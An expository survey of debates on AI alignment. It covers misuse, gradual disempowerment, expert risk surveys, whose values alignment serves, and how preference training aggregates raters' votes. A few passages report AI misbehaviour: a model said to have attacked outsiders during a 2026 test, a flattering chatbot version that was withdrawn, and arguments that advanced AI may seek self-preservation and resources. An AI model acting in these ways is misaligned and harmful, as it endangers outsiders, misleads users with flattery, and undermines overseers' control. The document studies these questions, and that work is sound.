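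### Misuse and harms that already exist

People who put other dangers first often accept that misalignment is possible, but they think AI is most likely to cause great harm when people use it against one another. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, risks such as inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and the decline of the free press become far more important than catastrophic misalignment. These risks can arise even when a system has exactly the objective its user intended, as when a government uses one to watch its critics.

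Misuse is a problem for the claim that solving everything else depends on solving alignment. Under the usual definition, an AI that writes a convincing fraudulent email for a criminal is aligned with its user. Training the model to refuse helps only a little, because a model asked to write a persuasive email often has no way to determine whether it is for marketing or theft. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore place the main defences elsewhere, such as in email filters and in screening orders for dangerous biological materials. Alignment with developers still helps against misuse, though it does not solve it, because developers cannot rely on a model to refuse criminals if it does not reliably follow their rules.

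The priorities can also conflict, so a government cannot simply combine the policies for each. Restricting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a dangerous superintelligence, but it would concentrate power. Making models widely available would help schools, hospitals and small businesses defend themselves, but it would make an uncontrollable system harder to contain.

### When every system serves its user

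A different objection is that people could lose control of their society even if engineers solved the problem completely for each machine. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without any AI seeking power or betraying anyone.

The argument begins with why economies and governments serve people at all. People influence these institutions directly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also because the institutions need their work. In the United States, wages account for about 60% of national income and consumer spending for about 70%. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas gain by supplying it and the buyer does something that other people will pay for. If machines do nearly all of this work more cheaply, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and producers have less reason to make what workers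 want.

Suppose a town has ten firms. Each pays £100,000 a year in wages, and the workers spend all of it, divided equally among the ten. An AI adviser tells one owner to replace the staff with machines that cost £60,000 a year from a supplier elsewhere. The owner would save £40,000 and lose only £10,000 in sales. The other nine owners' advisers recommend the same, and all ten owners agree. Each firm then saves £40,000 but loses £100,000 in sales, and the workers have no income, even though every adviser gave its owner the best advice about that owner's own decision. The example assumes that the workers find no other jobs and that nobody replaces their spending, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear could happen if AI outperforms people at almost everything.

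An owner who foresaw this could not prevent it alone, because a firm that kept its staff would lose business to firms that replaced theirs. Governments might intervene, but they face similar pressures. A state funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens and has less reason to represent them. Companies that profit from replacing people can also use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues expect these effects to reinforce one another.

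Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might stay wealthy, through shares or payments from the state, while machines make a growing share of the decisions and use a growing share of the resources. In the worse outcome, machines could outbid people for land and energy, leaving many people unable to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

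Accounts of gradual disempowerment depend on large predictions, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. Taxes and public ownership could also replace wages as a source of income if voters secured them while they still had influence. Kulveit and colleagues are right that income alone would not preserve people's power to decide, but it would rule out the worst economic outcome.

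Whether this is an alignment problem depends on the definition. If the true objective is what each owner wants from a business decision, all ten advisers are aligned. If the owners also want a prosperous town where people have a say, the advisers served only part of what they wanted, but no adviser could have achieved the rest alone. So even if aligning each system with its user is necessary for solving other problems, it may not be sufficient. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that people can lose control because AI disrupts their institutions, even if no AI gains the control they lose.

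### What researchers think

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers about Russell's version of the problem since 2016. In the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, respondents read a summary of his 2014 argument, including his claims about self-preservation and resources, and were then asked, "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" Of 1,322 people, 5% said it was not a real problem and 9% said it was not an important one, while 32% called it moderately important, 41% very important and 13% among the most important problems in the field. In total, 86% thought it at least moderately important, up from about two thirds in 2016.

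The survey also asked how valuable it was to work on the problem today, and how hard the problem was, compared with other problems in AI. The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Compared with other problems in AI | Much less | Less | About the same | More | Much more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable to work on, 2016 | 22% | 41% | 28% | 7% | 1.4% |
| Valuable to work on, 2023 | 8% | 22% | 39% | 22% | 9% |
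| Hard, 2016 | 7% | 19% | 42% | 23% | 10% |
| Hard, 2023 | 3% | 10% | 30% | 36% | 21% |

In 2023, 54% of respondents rated the problem very important or higher, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on than other problems. The rise since 2016 may partly reflect who took part, because AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the 2023 survey invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. All these answers predate the incidents of 2026.

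In a widely quoted finding from the same survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In one group, the median estimate of the probability that AI advances would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. In another group, the median estimate of the probability that this would happen because people could not control AI was 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. The wording evidently affected the answers, and the numbers are better evidence of how widespread the concern is than of how large the risk is. Only 15% of the researchers invited took part.

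Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The survey also asked about other dangers. Respondents most often expressed substantial or extreme concern about false information (86%), followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian control (73%) and inequality (71%). Of eleven traits that at least some leading AI systems might have in 2043, respondents rated taking actions to gain power the least likely.

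Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about the argument's premises. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. About half (51%) expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The experts tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they may not be able to control. Those who saw it as a tool also knew less about safety research, and 63% of all respondents had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence". Knowing the arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read the arguments. Only about a tenth of those invited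 responded, and around ten of the respondents were safety researchers.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the most recent forecasts by a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and at 10% if by then AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The panel attributed about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. These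 figures include misuse and accidents, so they do not measure how much of the risk comes from wrong objectives, but they suggest that the experts' view of the danger depends heavily on how capable they expect AI to become.

Prominent individuals disagree far more. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who considers it effectively zero. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes estimates of the chance of catastrophe from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (20%) and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (10–25%). Optimists also differ in their reasons. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into steps, found four optimists who trusted oversight and safeguards such as kill switches,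 three who expected AI to be indifferent to people or curious about them, two who expected rival systems to keep one another in check, and only one who relied on alignment succeeding.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts chaired by Bengio, includes loss of control among several major risks but does not put it first. It treats loss of control as one kind of malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, and covers malicious use and wider social risks separately. The report, which appeared in February, five months before the attacks on Hugging Face, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It also judged that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

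## The objection that the definition hides whose values count

Some critics object that people's values conflict with one another, while the argument that alignment is central to safety mostly considers conflict between people and machines. They argue that the definition, by referring to "the true underlying objective of its users", assumes that those users share one coherent set of values and treats the political question of whose values should count as already settled.

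The wording does not require this assumption, since a reader could compare the specified objective with each user's objective. But the same system could then be aligned for one user and misaligned for another, and the definition provides no way to choose between them.

The objection has three versions, and a navigation app can illustrate all of them. The simplest is that users want different things. One driver wants the fastest route and another wants to avoid motorways. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) argues that if people are not aligned with each other, it will be very hard to align AI with "humans in general". Its author guessed there was at least a 70% chance that someone had already considered the question exhaustively. The app can largely avoid the problem by letting each driver choose, but a city that uses similar software to plan a bus route cannot, because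 all the passengers share the route.

In another version of the objection, a system affects people who do not use it. The app may send hundreds of drivers down a quiet street whose residents have never used it. Letting each driver choose does not help the residents, and may make things worse for them if more drivers choose the shortcut.

The remaining version of the objection is that the company decides, whatever its users want. The app's owner might send drivers past shops that pay for the traffic. Drivers and residents could then agree and still not get what they want, because neither group writes the objective. A company can also overrule its users for good reasons, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT that people in its user trial had liked.

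### Preferences and other people's rights

The researcher Heather Roff raised the objection early, in a 2017 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. When she pressed people in the AI community on what they meant by "value-aligned AI", they typically answered "the user's values", although Russell had written of the values of the human race. Roff argued that they really meant preferences, which are valuable from one person's point of view. An objective value would hold whatever anyone preferred, and she suggested rights and duties concerning life, freedom and privacy as candidates. If someone sends an assistant to the pharmacy, for example, the other customers have a right to their places in the queue whether or not the user cares.

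Roff imagined an app designed to be its user's best friend. It notices that the user is stressed and clears all her meetings, including those she has to attend. When she asks for directions to lunch with a new friend, it decides that she has enough friends and takes her somewhere remote. Roff wrote that it would be far worse if the user hated other people and the app learned to serve that preference. Roff concluded that an aligned assistant must sometimes refuse, and that the real problem is to find what is good for people in general.

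The usual definition already covers the cancelled meetings and the missed lunch, since the user wanted neither. Of these examples, it misses only the user who hates people. One reader of the post replied that real people's preferences include the well-being of others, so a machine that fully modelled one person would not behave so selfishly. That is probably true for most users, but such a machine would protect other people only as far as its user cares about them.

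Appealing to objective values does not settle whose values count either, because people disagree about which values are objective. Roff accepted that someone who rejects objective values could align a system only with particular people or communities. Her argument about power does not depend on that dispute, because someone still has to decide whose preferences a system includes or leaves out, which she called "a moral and political choice".

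### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct from social alignment. A system has *direct alignment* if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on others. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, which include the welfare of everyone it affects. Only social alignment accounts for *externalities*, which are effects on people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated.

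In one of their examples, Ted builds a system to screen job applications and removes race from the data to avoid bias. The system picks up clues to race from names, addresses and universities, and its decisions are still biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted did not want biased decisions. In another example, Mark builds a recommender system to maximise engagement on a social network. He learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation and carries on. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system did what Mark wanted but harmed other people.

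Korinek and Balwit then consider a case in which Mark's system has the same effect but he is dismayed by it, and they count this as a failure of direct alignment. The software and the polarisation are the same in both cases, and only Mark's reaction differs. Under the mismatch definition, then, an operator could remove a misalignment by ceasing to object to the system's effects.

A socially aligned system can still hurt some people. Suppose the navigation app's shortcut is worth 50p a day to each of 400 drivers, and costs each of 30 households £10 a day in noise and danger. The drivers gain £200 and the households lose £300, so a society that counts every pound equally would reject the shortcut. If only ten households lived on the street, they would lose £100 and the same society would accept it. Korinek and Balwit agree that a system should weigh externalities but need not eliminate them.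 But a society that gave priority to whoever was worst off might decide differently, so even this calculation depends on a choice of values.

They call a system socially aligned if it never contradicts the rankings on which society generally agrees, such as that saving lives is good and discriminating against minorities is bad. They do not expect a society to agree on how to rank every option. Where people disagree, society may leave operators free to choose, as it does when companies compete and harm one another's business. Larger groups usually agree on less, so a system that serves the whole world has fewer agreed rankings to follow than one that serves a club. This definition makes social alignment possible despite disagreement, but a system could meet it and still take sides in every dispute.

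The distinction deals with harm to outsiders better than with the power of companies. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, operates and controls a system, but note that these could be different parties. They usually are for a chatbot, because a company builds and controls it while the user only types requests. A chatbot that follows its developer's wishes against its user's could count as directly aligned or misaligned, depending on which of them is the operator.

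They recommend different remedies for the two problems. Direct alignment needs better ways to identify a goal, convey it and carry it out. Social alignment also needs impact assessments, laws, taxes and informal pressure, some of them applied to the AI systems. They point out that bias was harder to establish in individual loan officers than it is in algorithms.

### Gaps in a contract

Lawyers and economists have long studied contracts that leave out things the parties care about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) likens a reward function to such a contract. Hadfield-Menell's 2016 game had a single human, but the 2018 paper compares the reward function with what "relevant humans" value, including the designer, the user and others the system affects.

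A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and courts cannot verify some of the facts. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas at $200, to be delivered next Tuesday, does not specify what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards, like incomplete contracts, are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

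Incomplete contracts still work because society fills the gaps. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in her path. The contract has no term about vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building machines that can consult a community's norms and institutions, as the worker does. They do not want designers to give the robot a fixed list of norms, because the right action depends on the setting. If the boxes hold equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody cares about the vase. But the vase might be sacred, and the injured might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and make recovery less likely.

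In this account, the community rather than the user determines part of what a machine should do, which gives outsiders such as the vase's owner some protection. It also raises the question of which community's norms the machine should consult. A court has the authority to decide when the parties to a contract disagree, but a chatbot has to fill most gaps immediately, using whatever its developer trained it to do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that any coherent measure of social welfare requires collective judgements about values, and that some people's values will inevitably lose out.

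### LaCroix's structural definition

LaCroix uses the same branch of economics to redefine the problem. When a principal delegates a task to an agent, things can go wrong because the agent has different aims or because the two have different information. A homeowner who hires a builder may be unable to judge his skill beforehand (*adverse selection*), see whether he cuts corners (*moral hazard*), or prove in court that he did (*non-verifiability*). Different aims alone need not cause problems, because a homeowner with full information could write a contract that makes good work in the builder's interest. Problems can also arise when the two share the same aims, since a builder who wants to please may still misunderstand what the homeowner wants.

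By LaCroix's definition, the value alignment problem can arise whenever a human delegates a task to an AI agent and at least one of two conditions holds. Either the agent's objective function does not match the true objective of the principal or principals, or the principal and the agent have different information. LaCroix then describes three axes along which a system can be misaligned:

- **Objectives:** how well the formal objective captures what the principals want.
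- **Information:** how well people can observe, understand and check the system.
- **Principals:** whose interests the system serves, among developers, companies, users, regulators and everyone else it affects.

Predictive policing, in which software assigns police patrols, can fail on all three. The stated purpose is to reduce crime, but the software predicts where crime will occur. Nobody can observe future crime, so the software is trained on past arrests, which partly measure where the police have been. Suppose a northern and a southern district have equal crime, and each patrol makes five arrests a month in either district. With six patrols in the north and four in the south, the police record 30 arrests and 20. Software that assigns patrols in proportion to arrests will keep them at six and four, and each month's arrests will seem to confirm its predictions. Software that moves one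 patrol a month to the district with more arrests will have all ten in the north after four months.

This is a failure on the objectives axis, because arrests are a poor proxy for crime, and a failure of information, because the arrest figures don't show the bias in how police collected them. On the principals axis, the residents whom the patrols affect most have the least access to the system and the least power to correct it. Better data would not necessarily help them, because even if the software predicted crime perfectly and the police were satisfied, residents might still prefer fewer searches and a youth club.

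LaCroix therefore argues that a system is aligned only to some degree and only with particular people, and may be misaligned with others. The more people one includes, the fewer specific preferences they all share, and the values they do share, such as justice and fairness, are too vague to guide a machine. LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect a wider range of people. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, was comparatively easy to align because its task was narrow and designers could state it formally.

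The definition does not remove the difficulty that the critics point out, because it still refers to the principals' "true objective". The principals axis has to address that difficulty. LaCroix also treats inner alignment as a problem of information, which fits poorly with the agent that ran past the coin. A developer who could see exactly what that agent had learned would still have an agent that ignored coins. Alignment may always be relative to someone, but nearly everyone agrees on some objectives. Korinek and Balwit's examples include avoiding human extinction.

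### Whether alignment is a matter of governance

LaCroix concludes from these axes that alignment is a problem of governance "rather than engineering alone", which institutions have to manage continuously because nobody can solve it permanently. Regulators and liability laws can influence which objectives companies pursue, audits and incident reports can give outsiders information, and public consultation and democratic oversight can change whose interests count. LaCroix would ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve this, instead of simply whether it is aligned.

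The argument does show that a correct specification is not enough. Mark's recommender system did exactly what he wanted, and better engineering would only have made it more effective. No experiment can determine how to weigh his wishes against those of people who never used his network.

But LaCroix also claims, more strongly, that alignment is "primarily socio-political", and this does not follow from the axes. If misalignment can arise independently on each axis, progress on whose interests count will not fix a system that is misaligned on another. A city could hold a fair vote on how its police software should behave and then find that the software did something else. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a test, the testers, the developer and the victims presumably all wanted it to stop, so a dispute over whose values should count does not explain that failure.

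LaCroix could fairly reply that the testers' decision to leave the model online was itself a matter of governance. But in this broad sense, almost every technology is a governance problem. A council makes the political decisions about whether to build a bridge, where to put it and who pays, while engineers still have to make it stand up. LaCroix says the framework complements technical work and does not replace it, which is easier to defend than the claim that alignment is primarily political.

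The same framework provides a good answer to proposals that rely on fair procedures. Some philosophers suggest that a system could count as aligned if everyone accepted the process that set its objective, even if they disagreed with the result. LaCroix replies that people who accept a process may still end up with a poor proxy or a system they cannot inspect. Some of them will have more expertise and influence over the process than others.

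### What 94 papers mean by values

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, by Andrew Smart and colleagues, suggests that alignment researchers rarely say whose values they mean. Of the 94 papers it annotated, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a proxy for them, and 91% named no specific group of people whose values the system should follow. Only 29 of the papers gave the number of people who had rated a model's answers, and that number was usually below 100.

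Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers that cited four influential papers about training models with human feedback, each with more than 1,000 citations. They collected 576 of these citing papers from 2016 to 2024, ranked them by citations, and kept the ones that treated value alignment as a central concern. Papers that build on training from human feedback are especially likely to use preferences, so the 82% may not hold for research that takes other approaches. The researchers do not claim that their sample is complete.

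At least two of the researchers annotated each paper, and discussed many of their disagreements but did not resolve them all. They put their overall agreement at around 85%, although the 15 questions in their published table average about 70%. Raw agreement can also be high by chance. Two people who each answered "no" at random for nine papers in ten would still agree on 82% of them. The table below therefore includes Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

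| Question about each paper | Main finding | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it define or describe values? | 79% did not | 75% | 0.22 |
| Does it treat values as preferences or principles? | 82% preferences | 86% | 0.47 |
| Does it say whose values it means? | 91% named no group | 80% | 0.30 |
| Does it treat values as measurable? | 90% did | 89% | 0.54 |
| Does it treat values as fixed or changing? | 53% fixed | 51% | 0.13 |
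| Does it describe values in their social context? | 66% did not | 53% | 0.24 |

Kappa can understate agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. A measure that adjusts for this gives scores between 0.50 and 0.71 for the questions about definitions, preferences and whose values count. Those findings are usable as rough estimates, but we can learn very little from the ones about fixed values and social context. In their review, McKinlay and colleagues searched for papers in a different way and also found that definitions were often shallow or missing.

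It is harder to tell why a paper doesn't specify whose values count. Its authors may assume that everyone shares their values, as the critics suspect. Or the paper may describe a method that works with anyone's values, just as a paper about camera lenses need not specify who will be photographed.

### The reply that these are separate questions

Many technical researchers would choose the second explanation. In their view, getting a system to pursue any chosen objective is a separate task from choosing it. Mechergui and Sreedharan set the moral question aside as "orthogonal" and describe their method as a way to enforce values once somebody has identified them. In 2018, Leike and colleagues similarly called reward modelling "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as people can supply enough feedback.

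Christiano likewise separated getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out what the right thing is. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he described a typical bad case as an AI that wants a lot of paperclips in the long run when humanity wants to flourish. People have very different ideas of flourishing, but hardly any of them involve a world full of paperclips. If developers cannot prevent that outcome, it matters little whose idea of flourishing they chose. This is the best reason to treat control over a system's objective as the first task.

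The reply is strongest when the aim is modest. Gabriel distinguishes a *minimalist* aim, tying AI to some plausible set of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, from a *maximalist* one, aligning it with the best values for a whole society or the world. Developers can pursue the minimalist aim without resolving most moral disputes. Burns and colleagues assume this in a 2023 paper, quoted by Smart and colleagues, where they write that researchers need not solve hard questions about human values before they can align an AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe.

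But even if the technical problem comes first, the question of whose values count may not be able to wait. A reliable way to make a powerful system obey its operator would be as useful to a dictator as to a hospital. If researchers find one before anyone has decided who may use it, whoever already controls the system will decide.

### Choices built into the methods

Some critics deny that the technical task can be separated from the choice of values, even in principle. Gabriel calls the idea that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like later the "simple thesis". He doubts it, because the way engineers build a system may limit which values they can load into it. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise total reward. That suits moral theories that judge actions by their results, but it fits less easily with rights, which are supposed to hold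 even when breaking them would produce a better overall result.

Suppose designers want a delivery robot to respect people's gardens, so they deduct 100 points whenever it enters one. The robot will go around a garden to deliver a parcel worth 50 points. If the parcel is worth 150 and the only way to deliver it in time is across the garden, the robot will cross, because it still gains 50. The designers meant to give the neighbours a right to keep the robot out, but a large enough reward outweighs the penalty. They could instead forbid the robot to enter gardens at all, but Gabriel notes that this requires people to specify the limits fully in advance, and that systems trained this way tend to respect them only approximately.

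Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, goes further and argues that an agent trained by reinforcement learning reasons like a utilitarian who judges each act by the pleasure it produces. The comparison is only partly right, because both maximise something, but utilitarians count everyone's welfare, while a reinforcement learner counts whatever its reward function includes. An assistant that maximises one user's satisfaction and ignores everyone else serves that user's self-interest, which is closer to egoism. This still supports the counter-reply, since whoever writes a reward function that includes only the user has already decided whose welfare counts.

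Gabriel points out that methods that learn values from people still require someone to decide whose behaviour the system should learn from, and whether to exclude people who behave badly. Gabriel and Ghazavi add that technical research has mostly studied one person with one machine, and has therefore paid less attention to *social value alignment*, which would require principles that the people affected widely endorse. Researchers who do consider many people often assume that the system should satisfy everyone's combined preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat this as a claim that needs its own defence.

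Training from human feedback shows how such decisions enter a product. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, which Smart and colleagues quote, acknowledges that the training aligned the model with "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". The same method would work with other raters, which supports the claim that it is neutral, but OpenAI had to choose some raters, and the finished model reflected that choice. Smart and colleagues also found researchers replacing human raters with language models to save time and money. The judgements then depend on those models' training, which makes it harder to tell whose values they express.

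Research on distant risks and decisions about current products also affect each other. Christiano worried that if companies used alignment methods to make chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive, frustrated users might turn against alignment research in general. Casper shared that worry but rejected the idea that work on existential safety is separate from near-term work.

The claim of separability is therefore more convincing for a method than for a system in use. A researcher can publish a way of fitting a model to any set of judgements without choosing the judges, but a company that releases a model has already chosen them, and its customers may not know how. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method, Constitutional AI, made them value-aligned. They add that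 nobody had independently evaluated the method.

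## Whether one objective can represent people who disagree

One way to keep the mismatch definition is to replace "the user's objective" with a combined objective that represents everyone a system serves. Developers would then check the specified objective against the combined one. This would be easy if people mostly wanted the same things, but if they don't, it requires a defensible way to combine what they want.

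### How much people disagree

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries, then had them talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They were split on how much it matters that a model shares their values, rating it 54 on average, with a wide spread. They also liked different models. If Americans saw the most popular model's answer beside answers from three others picked at random, they would choose it only 45% of the time.

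When the same participants wrote their own instructions for an AI, 49% asked for truthfulness, and no other value appeared in more than a quarter of the answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports that they meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Participants also disagreed about whether an AI should have a human-like manner and whether it should limit harmful content. But the answers averaged only 40 words, so people did not necessarily reject the values they left out, and someone who did not mention truthfulness probably still does not want to be lied to.

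Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 everyday requests and picked one of four set answers to each, which expressed different values. For example, a chatbot can comfort a grieving user by appealing to faith or by saying that healing takes time. In every country, choices clustered around a balanced middle, but many people clearly favoured religious or secular answers, or put security above self-expression or the reverse. The 21 language models in the study almost always gave secular, self-expressive answers in English, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

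Values also differ between countries. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used a values survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries. A simple program could tell which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time based on their answers, compared with 20% by guessing.

Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, studied disagreement within a single country. They gave 1,649 American adults ten dilemmas that set one value against another. In one, a user who has had a bad day at work wants a resignation letter. The assistant can first talk through savings and health insurance, which counts as helpfulness, or just write the letter, which counts as autonomy. The researchers put the same dilemmas to language models and kept the 23 that answered consistently enough.

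| Value | People who put it first | Models that put it first |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% | 9 |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 7 |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0 |
| Equity | 7.6% | 7 |

The table makes people look more divided than they are. On average, participants gave four of the five values about equal weight, and most people only slightly preferred their first value to their second. About a fifth of participants' choices also changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two options.

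OpenAI found more agreement when it asked the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to five to 20 sensitive requests. The company had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

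That 80% measures agreement with the document, and people may agree less with one another. If two people each side with the document on 80% of choices between two answers, and their disagreements with it are unrelated, they will agree with each other on only 68%. OpenAI also notes that the model that did the ranking was trained on human preference data, which may have influenced how it interpreted the document.

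The participants also wrote criteria for a good answer and rated others supplied to them. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published about 15,000 of these criteria. One request came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Some criteria called for a clear moral objection and others for a neutral, non-judgmental tone, so no answer could satisfy both.

### A cycle with three people

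Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara share an assistant and disagree about how it should handle a disputed political question. It can present both sides (A), take a stand (B) or decline to answer (C).

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A: both sides | B: take a stand | C: decline |
| Ben | B: take a stand | C: decline | A: both sides |
| Cara | C: decline | A: both sides | B: take a stand |

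Each person's ranking is sensible. Ben dislikes fence-sitting and would rather hear nothing. Cara thinks machines should stay out of politics, but if the assistant must speak, she wants balance. Yet Ann and Cara prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cara prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever answer the assistant gives, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

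If majorities in a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, whoever sets the order of voting can decide the result. If the group votes on A against B first and puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with C against A, B wins. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that a reward model cannot represent this pattern. A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's.

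In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that better voting methods cannot remove the difficulty entirely. Suppose a group of two or more people may rank three or more options in any order. Arrow looked for a method that always turns their rankings into one consistent ranking and meets three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking does too.
- How the combined ranking orders two options depends only on how people order those two.
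- No single person's preferences always prevail over everyone else's.

He proved that no method meets all three. Even so, majority votes never form a cycle if all the possible answers lie on one scale, such as from cautious to frank, and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite. Developers cannot count on this, because their models answer questions on every subject and people judge the answers in more than one way.

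### Slight and strong preferences

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, which do not show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose 60 people each value option A at 6 and option B at 5, while another 40 each value A at 1 and B at 9. A wins the vote by 60 to 40, but its average value is 4, compared with 6.6 for B.

Now suppose the majority feels strongly and the minority does not. Each of the 60 values A at 9 and B at 1, while each of the 40 values A at 5 and B at 6. The vote is still 60 to 40, but A's average is 7.4 and B's is 3. Someone who sees only the votes cannot tell which of these two groups cast them.

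The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up how much people gain. His 1955 theorem, as summarised in *The Sign Estimator* (2025), assumes that individuals and society all follow the standard rules of rational choice under uncertainty, that society treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Society must then rank options by the sum of individual utilities. This avoids cycles, since numbers can always be ranked consistently. But the theorem gives no way to compare one person's utility of 9 with another's 6. People who know that strong feelings count for more also have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

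### Preference training as a voting rule

Developers who train a chatbot on human ratings are already combining people's preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard method ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs of answers.

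Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and two raters rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters think A is the best answer, but B gets the highest score because it beats C every time. Without C, A would have won. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) therefore criticises standard training for sometimes overruling a majority and for letting an irrelevant option change the result. The calculation is the same in Xing's example of raters who overlook subtle advantages, although those raters agreed about which answer was best.

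One argument for Borda count here is that every rater ranks B first or second, while two of the five rank A last. People who want a compromise may prefer Borda count's result to the majority's. But a developer who chose the training method for its convenience has not considered whether compromise is the right aim.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a problem that Siththaranjan and colleagues take from the voting literature. If two of A's three supporters claim to rank C above B, B's win rate against C falls from 100% to 60% and its average win rate falls to 50%. A then has the highest average, at 60%.

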